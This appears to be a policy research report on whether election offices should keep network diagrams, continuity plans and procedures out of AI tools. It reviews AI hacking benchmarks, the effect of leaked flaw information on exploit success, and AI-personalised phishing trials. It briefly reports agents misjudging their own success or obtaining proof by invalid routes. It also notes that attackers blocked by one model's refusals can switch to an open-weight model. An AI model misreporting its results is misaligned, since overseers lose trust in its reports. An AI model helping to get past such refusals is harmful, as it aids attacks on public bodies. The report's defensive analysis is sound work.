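AISI's latest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the lag has changed little. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi four months later, in October, and published its weights in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

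OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model with the same hacking ability would appear between March and June 2027. The lag could easily change, but an office writing a rule that will apply for several years should probably assume that such a model will exist in that time.

The free model GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6 on AISI's single-skill tasks. Opus 4.6 was one of the models that RAND used in its retest, so an attacker with GLM-5.2 could probably solve many of the challenges that defeated RAND's human participants. Running such models is also affordable. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

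### Networks with nobody defending them

None of these tests had people trying to stop the attack. AISI's early ranges also lacked defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. Success there shows that an agent can find and exploit a route through a secured network, but it is not direct evidence that the agent could avoid detection, keep its access after defenders noticed it, or do serious damage to a working organisation.

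Other differences between the tests and real networks make an agent's job harder, and some could work either way.

| Feature of AISI's tests | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Nobody watches or responds | Easier |
| The model starts with some access | Easier than an attack from outside |
| The model has no internet access (Zero Energy) | Probably harder |
| AISI limits how much text the model can process (the early ranges) | Harder |
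| There are no cloud systems or real users (Zero Energy) | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |

AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than one range shows. That is fair as a description of the models' skill, but the 12 successes in 12 attempts are not a minimum success rate against real companies, where a security team might disconnect the first machine that behaves strangely.

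How much the missing defenders matter depends on the target. A large bank has staff who watch its network day and night, while a county election office with no security specialist may have only antivirus software and perhaps an outside company that checks its alarms during working hours. An undefended range may be a realistic test of an attack on such an office.

Officials see less dramatic effects in the real world than in the test results, though this is changing. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. In November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely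 available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

Attacks have lagged behind test results, perhaps because safeguards worked, criminals were slow to change their habits, or the record number of fixes closed many of the holes in time. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects the lag to end. He warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because AI can find long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

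RAND and AISI both want tests with active defenders. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. But they would be especially useful for judging whether to withhold a diagram, because a diagram is valuable partly for helping an intruder move quickly and quietly, and a test without active defenders doesn't measure the benefit of speed or stealth.

### How a high baseline changes the value of a secret

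On Zero Energy, a network diagram could hardly have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, because the model succeeded every time. Twelve successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20 if the true rate were 78%, so the most a diagram could plausibly add there is 22 percentage points, and probably much less. It might still save time. If a security team were looking for intruders, saving time would raise the chance of success:

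chance of finishing unseen = (1 − chance of detection each hour)^(hours the attack takes)

Suppose defenders have a 4% chance of noticing the attack each hour, an unnoticed attack always succeeds, and a diagram halves the time the attack takes. These assumptions are invented, but the starting times in the table come from the Zero Energy runs.

| Time without the diagram | Success without it | Success with it | Information effect |
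|---|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 18% | 42% | 24 points |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 53% | 73% | 20 points |
| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run) | 81% | 90% | 9 points |

On an undefended network, the diagram would add nothing to the chance of success in any of these cases. With defenders present, it would help the slower model a lot, but help much less once the attack takes only five hours. It would also add little for a very weak attacker, because an attack that needed 200 hours would almost always fail, and halving the time would raise its chance of success only to about 2%. Under these assumptions, inside information helps most when the attacker has a realistic chance of success but is not nearly certain to succeed.

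The result also depends on whether the agent could find the same facts by exploring. Once inside a network, an agent can usually work out which machines exist and what software they run. It is less likely to discover which alarms the staff actually check or where they keep an offline backup. As models improve, an equipment list may become much less useful to an intruder, while facts about alarms and backups remain useful.

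AI could also make a stolen secret more dangerous by letting attackers use it sooner and with less expertise. An office might need a week to change its firewall settings after discovering that they were stolen, while an AI agent could attack that same evening. A thief with files from many organisations no longer needs a specialist to study each one. Salt Typhoon took configuration files from about 70 organisations. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the Zero Energy range, one attempt on each would cost less than $12,000, although real networks might take far more work.

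Keeping the network layout secret may therefore do little to protect a poorly defended office from an attacker who has the best models without safeguards, and fixing the weak points would do more. Few attackers have such access yet. Many are more likely to have an open-weight model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can break into some secured networks but did not complete AISI's hardest range. A good network diagram might let these attackers break into networks they otherwise couldn't.

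## Does inside information make AI attacks more successful?

Inside information usually makes AI attacks more successful, but the published experiments measure this only indirectly. Researchers have told models about flaws in software and counted how many more of those flaws the models could then exploit. The gain ranges from 2.5 to 80 percentage points. No public experiment appears to have given an attacking model a network diagram, a continuity plan or an election procedure and compared its success with that of the same model without the document.

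Anyone can read a published description of a flaw, so the description isn't inside information. But in these experiments the model is also told that its target has the flaw, which an outsider may not know. Someone attacking a county's server has to work out which of many thousands of known flaws it has, if any. Telling the model which flaw its target has is like giving it one line of a leaked vulnerability scan.

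### GPT-4 with and without a description

The best-known result comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which gave an agent running GPT-4 up to five attempts at each of 15 known flaws in open-source software. When the agent had the official description of the flaw, usually from a public catalogue called CVE, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). Without the description, it exploited one (7%). The model, tools and targets were the same, so the description accounts for the difference.

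With only 15 flaws tested, the size of that difference is uncertain. The results are consistent with a true effect of about 50 percentage points as well as one of 80. In the 87% figure, a flaw counts as exploited if any of five attempts worked, and a single attempt succeeded only 40% of the time. Memorized training data does not explain the result, because the agent exploited 9 of the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended.

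Without descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in a third of cases, but it could exploit only one of the flaws it found. The descriptions therefore seem to have helped GPT-4 exploit flaws as well as find them. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited nothing even with descriptions, so such information is little help to a model too weak to use it.

A larger test found a much smaller effect. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agent designs, all running GPT-4o, on 40 critical flaws in web applications. Its reported success rates conflict. The results section gives 13% without descriptions of the flaws and 25% with descriptions, while the introduction gives 13% as the best rate with descriptions. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the original results as 10% without descriptions and 12.5% with them, a difference of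 one flaw.

Both experiments used the same kind of official descriptions, so differences in the flaws and agents must account for much of the gap between 80 points and 2.5 points. Fang's agent could search the web, which may have helped it find more information about a flaw once it had been told which one to look for.

One of Zhu's agents did better without descriptions of the flaws. It looked for any way in, and sometimes found a flaw that was easier to exploit than the one described. Real attackers rarely care which flaw they use, so hiding one weakness may not protect an office that leaves an easier one in place.

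### From a hint to a full report

Two benchmarks from 2025 varied the amount of information in steps. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. An agent had to produce an input that triggered a particular flaw, and it always had the program's source code. At higher levels it also received a short description of the flaw, then a crash record showing where the flaw was, and finally the developers' fix.

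An agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws when given only the code, and on 9.4% when also given a description, typically about two dozen words long. The crash record and the fix raised success much further. Vendors often publish fixes, so an attacker may be able to get the fix, the most revealing of these materials, legally.

The scoring probably exaggerates the effect, because an agent without a description usually got no credit for triggering a different flaw. The effect was also smaller for the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training ended. The agent triggered five of these without descriptions and eight with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

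*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI agents on 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. Each agent had three attempts at each task. The agents succeeded on between 0% and 12.5% of the tasks with no hint, and on between 32.5% and 67.5% when given the full report that the flaw's discoverer had written. The average success rate rose from 4% to 47%.

An agent's score without hints poorly predicted what it could do with the reports. The agent running GPT-4.1 found nothing by itself but exploited 55% of the flaws once it had the reports. A model that fails every test without inside information could therefore still be dangerous to an office whose scan results have leaked.

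But the two conditions differed in more than the report. Agents with the report had to exploit one specific flaw, while those without it could use any known flaw in that version of the system. Agents with the report also received other facts they needed, such as the identifier of a particular record in the test system. That identifier is closer to inside information than the description of the flaw, but the experiment can't show how much it helped.

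When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a small hint, naming only the general type of flaw, the total value of the rewards for flaws the agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. But there are fewer than 1,000 types, so an attacker with enough computing power could try them all. Keeping the type secret therefore adds little protection, as with Shannon's ciphers of unknown type.

### Tests with newer models

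The best recent evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who ran four newer models on a corrected version of CVE-Bench. The original scoring had counted some failed attacks as successes. Each model had 16 attempts at 40 flaws, with and without a description. They also built a self-improving agent that examines each failure and rewrites its own instructions and reference notes before trying again.

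| Model | Simple agent, without → with description | Effect | Self-improving agent, without → with description | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% → 37.5% | 17.5 points | 37.5% → 45% | 7.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 17.5% → 30% | 12.5 points | 27.5% → 40% | 12.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 15% → 27.5% | 12.5 points | 25% → 32.5% | 7.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 15% → 27.5% | 12.5 points | 32.5% → 32.5% | None |
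| Average | 17% → 31% | 14 points | 31% → 38% | 7 points |

On average, the self-improving agent without a description did exactly as well as the simple agent with one. Improving the agent also halved the description's benefit. An attacker's skill can thus partly replace information. The differences are small, since 7 points on 40 flaws is fewer than three flaws, but no model gained more from the description after the agent improved.

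The description also helped more when the agent could make more attempts. With a single attempt, it raised the simple agent's average success only from 15% to 19%. After 15 more attempts, the average was 31% with a description but only 17% without one, perhaps because the agent without one kept searching in the same wrong places. A leaked scan result may therefore matter most when nobody notices the failed attempts.

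A stronger model's score has less room to improve with inside information. Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 90% on 34 of the CVE-Bench tasks without descriptions or source code, so descriptions could have added at most 10 percentage points. But OpenAI used the original version of the benchmark, and scoring errors may have inflated the result.

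Other agents still have trouble finding flaws. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open-source agents on 50 web flaws and scored the search separately from the attack. With accurate information about the flaw, agents exploited up to 90%. When they had to search for themselves, they found only about half. Suppose an agent found half of the flaws and could exploit 90% of those:

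0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 45%

The information would then raise the agent's success rate from 45% to 90%. This estimate is rough because the flaws an agent finds may also be the easiest to exploit. The agents failed mainly because they misread the untidy output of their scanning tools. A neat equipment list might leave them with less of that output to interpret.

In *CyberBinGym* (2026), newer models had more difficulty exploiting flaws than finding them. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each received 100 programs in two compiled versions, one from before a security fix and one from after it, with no description of the flaw. The share of flaws they identified was 64 to 79 percentage points higher than the share they exploited, so each model identified at least 64% and exploited at most 36%. In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4 could exploit most flaws that researchers described to it but could find few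 by itself.

The newer models had already identified most of the flaws, so a description would probably have added little to their success. But they could compare the program with its fixed version, which reveals a great deal, so the result is weak evidence of how well they find flaws without a fix.

### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

The table lists the experiments in order of the models' age. It gives averages where a study tested several models or agents, except for CVE-Bench, where it gives the best rate.

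| Study | Models | Information added | Without | With | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Description | 7% | 87% | 80 points |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Description | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Description | 3.5% | 9.4% | 6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight agents from early 2025 | Full report | 4% | 47% | 43 points |
| Fan and colleagues, simple agent | Four models from 2025–26 | Description | 17% | 31% | 14 points |
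| Fan and colleagues, self-improving agent | The same four | Description | 31% | 38% | 7 points |

The table shows no steady trend. The tasks differ so much that the choice of test matters more than the age of the model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are closely related, but their results are at opposite ends of the range.

Comparisons within one benchmark are more useful. On CVE-Bench, a description of the vulnerability helped GPT-4o exploit one more flaw and helped the simple agents of 2025–26 exploit five to seven more. It could have helped GPT-5.3-Codex exploit at most three or four more. The effect therefore seems to have grown as models became able to use the information, then shrunk as they became able to do without it. The invented figures for attack times followed the same pattern. The evidence for this pattern is weak because the benchmark version and the number of attempts allowed differed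 between tests.

If the pattern holds, inside information will lose value first on easy targets, where strong models already succeed without help. It could become more valuable on well-defended networks that are still slightly too difficult for those models. The experiments didn't test facts that a model can't find by probing the target, so the pattern may not hold for them.

### Tools, budgets and refusals

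Other changes can affect an attack as much as a description does. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, including a copy of the one involved in the Equifax data breach. Without special tools, no model completed an attack, and only one stole any files.

The researchers then gave the models a toolkit called Incalmo, which translates a model's general plan into the exact commands it needs. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more. The models had no more secret information about the networks than before, so the improvement came from being able to carry out their plans.

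The networks had no active defences, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these networks in mind. An attacker would need to adapt the toolkit for a real target. Newer models may have less need for a toolkit like this, since GPT-6.2 Astra built and repaired its own tools on AISI's Zero Energy range.

Several other studies changed one thing at a time. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) gave a DeepSeek model tools for analysing how a program runs, and the model succeeded about twice as often as earlier agents on CyberGym's tasks. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5's success rate from 7.7% to 22% on a sample of 300 flaws by letting it reason longer. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of a set of hacking challenges with a budget of $0.80 per attempt, and 86.4% with a budget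 of $2.10.

Refusals can matter more than all of this. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and solved the other 11. Claude Fable 5 refused every time. DeepSeek V4 Flash never refused, so an attacker blocked by one company's safeguards could have switched to a free model and solved most of the challenges.

These percentages come from different tests and can't be ranked precisely, but they show that a description of a flaw is only one of several things that can change an attack's success rate by 10 percentage points or more. An office has some control over its own documents but none over an attacker's tools, budget or choice of model. Withholding information can therefore be worthwhile even if the information would help an attacker only modestly, as long as withholding it has few drawbacks.

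### General hacking knowledge and facts about one site

General knowledge of how to break into systems is useful almost everywhere because organisations use the same products. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) cites industry studies showing that over 90% of the thousand largest companies control logins mainly through Microsoft's Active Directory. Someone who learns its common weaknesses in one network can look for them in others.

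Models used to benefit from reading such background material during an attack. Happe describes a 2024 experiment in which the material doubled an agent's performance, while better planning improved results sixfold. By 2025, Happe's team had found that newer models already knew enough to attack a company network without such material.

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

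The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.17

Removing material from Kimi K3.1 Pro made it somewhat less capable but did not make it safe. It still matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of AISI's ranges. A model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what its developer removed. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an attacker could also supply the missing material in a prompt or train the model further.

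Moonshot's result has little bearing on whether a county should keep its diagram out of training data. One county's diagram would not noticeably improve a model's hacking skills, so the only worry is that the model might later repeat it. An AI company can train a model on everything public about firewalls, but the model would still lack the rules on that county's firewall, and the county decides who gets those.

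### How far a flaw description resembles a network diagram

The experiments are good evidence about leaked vulnerability scans and penetration test reports, which list flaws in a particular system. They are fairly good evidence about equipment lists that include software versions, because an attacker can look up the known flaws in each version, though the attacker would still have to check whether staff had fixed them.

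A flaw description is a poor substitute for a network diagram. It identifies something broken on one machine, whereas a diagram shows how machines connect and may reveal no flaw at all. That suggests a smaller effect for the diagram. But most of the experiments involved a single program or website, and a diagram could help at many points in a longer attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a diagram raises the chance of completing each one from 80% to 90%:

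- Without the diagram: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%
- With the diagram: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

A small advantage at each step would become a 26-point advantage overall. These figures are invented, and the real effect could be much larger or close to zero.

The closest published test of information about network structure concerns defence. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers gave models an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take from one point to another, and had them rate strategies for protecting the system. The models' judgements stayed close to the mathematically best answer even after the researchers replaced the names of the security measures with anonymous labels. When they removed the graph as well, the models gave the best strategy an average score of 4.31 and preferred a cruder one, which scored 5.42.

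Models can evidently make good use of a network diagram, and they need the connections more than the names. Removing the names therefore won't make a diagram useless to a thief who knows which office it came from. But these models were judging written plans, and an attacker who can explore the real network might discover the connections without a diagram.

A model may also fail to make good use of a document it has. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) describes agents that opened and analysed a file on a company's shared drive but missed a hint in it about login details. Newer models would probably miss less, but tests still need to measure what a model achieves with a document, because a person's opinion of how sensitive it is may be wrong.

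Continuity plans and election procedures are even less like anything tested in these experiments. They may help an attacker choose a target, time an attack or deceive staff, but a test that only counts exploited flaws would not measure these effects.

Existing benchmarks also don't show how much an attacker gains from source code, because CyberGym and BountyBench always provide it and CVE-Bench never does. Many tests give the attacker no inside information, including *PentestEval* (2025), which provides neither source code nor internal system information. This is a sensible way to compare models as outsiders, but it can't show how much leaked information would help them.

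### An experiment that would test diagrams directly

Researchers could measure how much a network diagram helps an AI agent attack by building about ten simulated office networks with different layouts. They would run the same agent and model many times on each network, with the same budget and starting access, and randomly choose which documents the agent receives on each run.

| Documents the agent receives | What the result would show |
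|---|---|
| The office's public records | How well an attacker does without a leak |
| Public records and another office's diagram | Whether an irrelevant diagram helps or misleads |
| Public records and the correct diagram | The information effect of the diagram |
| Public records and the diagram without names or addresses | How much protection redaction gives |
| Public records and the equipment list | Whether the list matters more than the layout |
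| Public records and the continuity plan | Whether the plan changes the target or the damage |

To test whether the diagram helps AI agents attack, researchers should give every agent the public records. Otherwise, they would credit the diagram with facts that an attacker could have found on the county's website.

The researchers should not rely on the agent to report its own success, because *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) found that current systems often misjudge whether they have succeeded and sometimes obtain the proof by guessing or by an invalid route. A hidden string on the target machine would help confirm success, but someone should also check how the agent got it. For the continuity plan, the researchers would need to record which systems the agent attacked and how long the office would take to recover.

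Each test needs many runs, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs by four models against one target. The most consistent model succeeded fully in 85% of its runs. An overloaded service cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. Researchers should count such interruptions separately, because otherwise they could attribute a difference in success rates to a document when a busy server caused it.

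Suppose the diagram raises success from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each set of documents would need about this many runs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

The six sets would need about 564 runs. Model fees would be about $26,000 at AISI's estimate of $46 for a long run with GLM-5.2, or about $95,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly four times as many runs. These estimates assume that every run is independent, so researchers would need more runs if the effect varied a lot between networks.

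The experiment should include a weak, a mid-level and a strong model to test whether the effect rises and then falls. It should also include defenders who respond to alarms. Including defenders and building the networks would make the experiment much more expensive than the model fees alone.

AISI could run a simpler version sooner by giving an agent an accurate map of one of its existing ranges. The Last Ones would suit a model like Mythos Preview, which completed that range in only some of its attempts, so a map could plausibly raise its success rate.

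## Are continuity plans and election procedures as useful to an attacker as a network diagram?

Continuity plans and election procedures are probably less useful than a network diagram for breaking in, but a leaked continuity plan could make a successful attack much more damaging. Most written election procedures are already public, so an attacker gains little by getting them from an AI system. There is no direct test of either kind of document, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which AI wrote deceptive emails using facts about the recipients.

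### What a leaked continuity plan could add

A continuity plan mixes sensitive facts with ordinary ones. Its contact list may include mobile numbers for managers and suppliers, which would help a caller impersonate one of them. The plan also identifies the fallback site, which may be less secure than the main office because people rarely use it, and the order of recovery shows which services matter most. Other parts, such as the template for a public notice, would be much the same in another county's plan.

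The sensitive facts mostly affect how much damage an attack does, whereas a diagram mostly affects whether it succeeds. In the earlier invented example, a diagram with a 1% chance of leaking added $200 a year to expected losses. Suppose a continuity plan has the same chance of leaking and an attack still succeeds 20% of the time, but the attacker can now disable the fallback too, which adds $1 million to the damage:

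0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $400 a year

On these figures, leaking the plan costs twice as much as leaking the diagram, even though the plan never helps anyone break in.

The extra damage depends on whether the attacker can use what the plan reveals. If the backup is a set of disks in a locked cupboard, its location is of little use to someone in another country. If it is a server on the main network, a capable agent might find it without the plan. The plan helps most when an intruder could reach the backup but would struggle to find it by exploring.

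Restricting access to a continuity plan also carries risks. If ransomware encrypts the network that holds the only copy, staff can't read the plan when they need it. People outside the office need parts of it too. *A Quick Reference Guide for Election Officials*, from Protect Democracy and the Brennan Center, covers possible federal interference in the 2026 midterms. It advises offices to write continuity plans with other local jurisdictions and, if possible, the state's election chief, in case someone seizes or destroys voting equipment. It also recommends rehearsing roles with local police and agreeing on how to communicate with whoever runs off-site storage.

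The same guide tells offices to limit access to sensitive materials. An office can follow both pieces of advice by giving each partner only the part it needs. The storage company, for example, needs a phone number and a procedure, but not the order in which the county will restore its servers.

An office can also get some help from AI without uploading its plan. In a 2026 bulletin, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that advises election offices, announced a natural disaster pack for its practice scenarios. Staff could give a chatbot a public scenario like this, ask what a good plan should cover, and compare the answer with their own plan by hand. The chatbot would miss problems specific to the office, such as two services that depend on the same spare generator.

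### Public and guarded election material

Election offices make much of their work public so that voters, candidates and parties can check it. Procedure manuals, tests of voting equipment and post-election audits are generally public, although the details vary by state. Kerckhoffs' reasoning about ciphers applies well to these procedures, because a good audit should catch a wrong count even if the person who altered it knew exactly how the audit worked. That person must not know in advance which ballots officials will check, so officials can pick them at random, in public, after the count.

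Passwords, security plans and custody schedules need more protection. A custody schedule lists who will move ballots or equipment, when, and by what route, so it is most sensitive before the move. Afterwards, the record of who had the ballots helps show that nobody tampered with them. An office might reasonably withhold the schedule in October and release the completed log in December.

Some of the most harmful election records are lists of passwords or voters, not procedures. CISA suggests that election offices rehearse how they would respond if someone stole a list of administrator passwords, or if a list of confidential voters were sent to a news organisation by mistake. Confidential voters are people whose details the state hides, often because they have fled an abuser.

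CISA describes a real case in which a local election office answered a public records request with a spreadsheet that included the last four digits of voters' Social Security numbers. The office asked the requester to delete the digits, confirmed the deletion, and then wrote to about 500,000 voters. CISA doesn't mention AI in its account. It recommends that a team from across the office review material before its release, and that the office train its lawyers on what counts as sensitive.

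CISA defers to state law on what to redact. Florida's public records law, for example, exempts network diagrams and details of hardware and software configurations. A separate exemption covers security plans for public buildings, including threat response and evacuation plans, and lets agencies share them with each other for official work. Both exemptions apply to public bodies in general. They would cover an election office's firewall settings but perhaps not every page of its continuity plan. They also don't settle whether staff may give an exempt file to an AI provider.

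### Federal advice on AI for election offices

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action*, a guide published in March 2026, gives the most specific federal advice. It tells officials never to put "internal security procedures or plans" into AI, along with voters' personal information, privileged communications and unpublished information. The ban has no exception for approved accounts, so it would probably cover most of a continuity plan. Yet the guide also tells officials to use paid workplace accounts "for sensitive work", without specifying which sensitive work the ban still allows.

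The guide's own examples are hard to fit within these rules. In one, officials uploaded or linked to an office manual and asked AI for a training module on provisional ballots. That is fine if the manual is already on the county's website, but an internal manual is unpublished information. In another, staff entered a spreadsheet of poll workers' skills and preferences so that AI could assign shifts and keep apart people who couldn't work together. An office doing the same should replace the names with codes, because the guide's checklist also rules out personal information in prompts.

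Other advisers focus on the type of account. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), written with Arizona State University and the consultancy The Elections Group, recommends government-grade or corporate accounts, and zero data retention for offices with particularly sensitive data. In *Government-Specific AI Tools*, Timmons advises against using free versions of AI tools for election work, except for very limited, low-risk tasks, but thinks an ordinary commercial version is enough for some offices.

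These positions agree that staff can safely use a public manual with almost any tool. They differ on whether staff can use an internal procedure in a well-protected account. The commission's ban is easier for a busy office to apply, but it treats a routine internal checklist the same as a plan of the alarm system.

### Phishing experiments

A remote attacker would most plausibly use facts from a continuity plan or an election manual for spear phishing, the sending of deceptive emails tailored to their recipients. Three experiments suggest how much such facts might help.

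For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for facts about each person and wrote them an email. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates for the same number of people, so it is not an independent replication.

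Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger field test, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which sent emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training. They found public information linked to about half of the addresses. Small open-weight models used it to write personalised emails to 3,310 people, and a phishing researcher wrote emails to another 100 using the same kind of information. Everyone else received a generic email.

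The third experiment (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, *Engineered Persuasion*, 2026) varied the amount of information in steps. GPT-4o wrote phishing emails to 180 US workers using facts they had supplied about their jobs. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and said what they would do with each one, but had no real link to click.

| Study | Email | Clicked, or said they would |
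|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary spam | 12% |
| | One expert-written email for the whole group | 54% |
| | AI-written, personalised | 54% |
| | AI-written, personalised, checked by a person | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| | Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| | AI-written, personalised | 10.0% |
| | Personalised by a person | 24.2% |
| Francia and colleagues | Names the workplace | 31.9% |
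| | Adds name and job title | 36.4% |
| | Adds job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| | Adds a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% |

Comparisons within each study are informative, but the rates cannot be compared between studies because the participants and the warnings they received were so different.

In the German test, generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar test on roughly 9,000 employees of a US university, in which AI-written emails posing as internal messages did as well as human-written ones and sometimes better. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Election Administration* (2025) therefore goes too far in warning that AI-generated text can "dramatically increase" phishing success, unless it means personalised text. AI clearly makes personalising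 emails cheaper. Czybik's team paid about three cents per email, while the human author needed seven minutes for each one.

Personal facts did seem to help. The AI's personalised emails got more than twice as many clicks as the generic ones, but the true gain may be smaller. Most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who may behave differently. When the researchers also sent generic emails to some people with public information, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across groups. The emails also differed in topic. For example, a generic email might ask for a password reset, while a personalised one might invite the recipient to a conference.

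More facts about a person did not always produce a more effective email. In the German test, the people with the most public information were significantly less likely to click. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles until little personal detail was left, but prominent people may also be more careful. In Heiding's experiment, one email offering research posts to students did as well as emails based on individual profiles. But each group had only about 25 people, so the result is also consistent with a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction.

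The human author's 24.2% rate suggests that skill in using the facts matters at least as much as having them. That figure comes from only 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is higher than the models' rates. The models in this test had at most 14 billion parameters, and today's best models could probably do better with the same facts.

### Whether procedures would improve a phishing email

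Francia's experiment comes closest to measuring how much information helps this kind of attack, because it varied only the facts and kept the model the same. Using the full set of facts instead of the workplace name alone raised the rate at which participants said they would click by 11 percentage points. The gain was statistically clear only once the facts included a coworker and a shared project, which outsiders may not know. A contact list or an internal project plan could supply these details.

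Among the 358 emails written with the full set of facts, participants said they would click on 47.3% of the 300 in which a named sender mentioned the coworker. The published percentages imply a rate of only about 21% for the other 58. GPT-4o chose which emails would mention the coworker, so the gap may have other causes.

Among people who said they wouldn't click, the share who would report the email also fell, from 37% to 28%, as the emails included more facts. An office could therefore get fewer warnings as well as more clicks.

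An election manual could help an attacker imitate a real task, such as confirming a delivery of ballots. Participants often trusted messages that matched their routine and distrusted those that didn't. One noticed a fake because it mentioned lesson plans, which weren't part of that person's job. But an attacker can usually download the public manual, so keeping it out of a chatbot doesn't deny them the information. Staff who know the procedure well are also better able to notice an odd request. If the manual's procedure is to request delivery changes only by phone, an emailed request should look suspicious.

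Internal facts probably matter more in small offices. If each employee independently clicks on 4% of generic emails and 10% of personalised ones, the chance that at least one person clicks is:

| Staff who receive the email | Generic | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 41% |
| 20 | 56% | 88% |
| 100 | 98% | Almost 100% |

An attacker who emails 100 people needs to know very little about them to deceive someone. Personal facts help most when there are few people to deceive, as in many election offices. A click is also only the first step in an attack, and Czybik's team recommend a second login check and limits on what each account can access. These measures protect an office no matter how the attacker learned a coworker's name.

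### Wrong answers to voters

Withholding public procedures from AI could harm voters, who increasingly ask chatbots how to vote. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries, on questions people commonly type into Google. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The non-profit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

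About a third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The non-profit replied that the web version gave comparable results. Time reported a higher error rate from another study in September, with nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated (Nix, 2026, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*). Counting incomplete answers may explain much of the difference.

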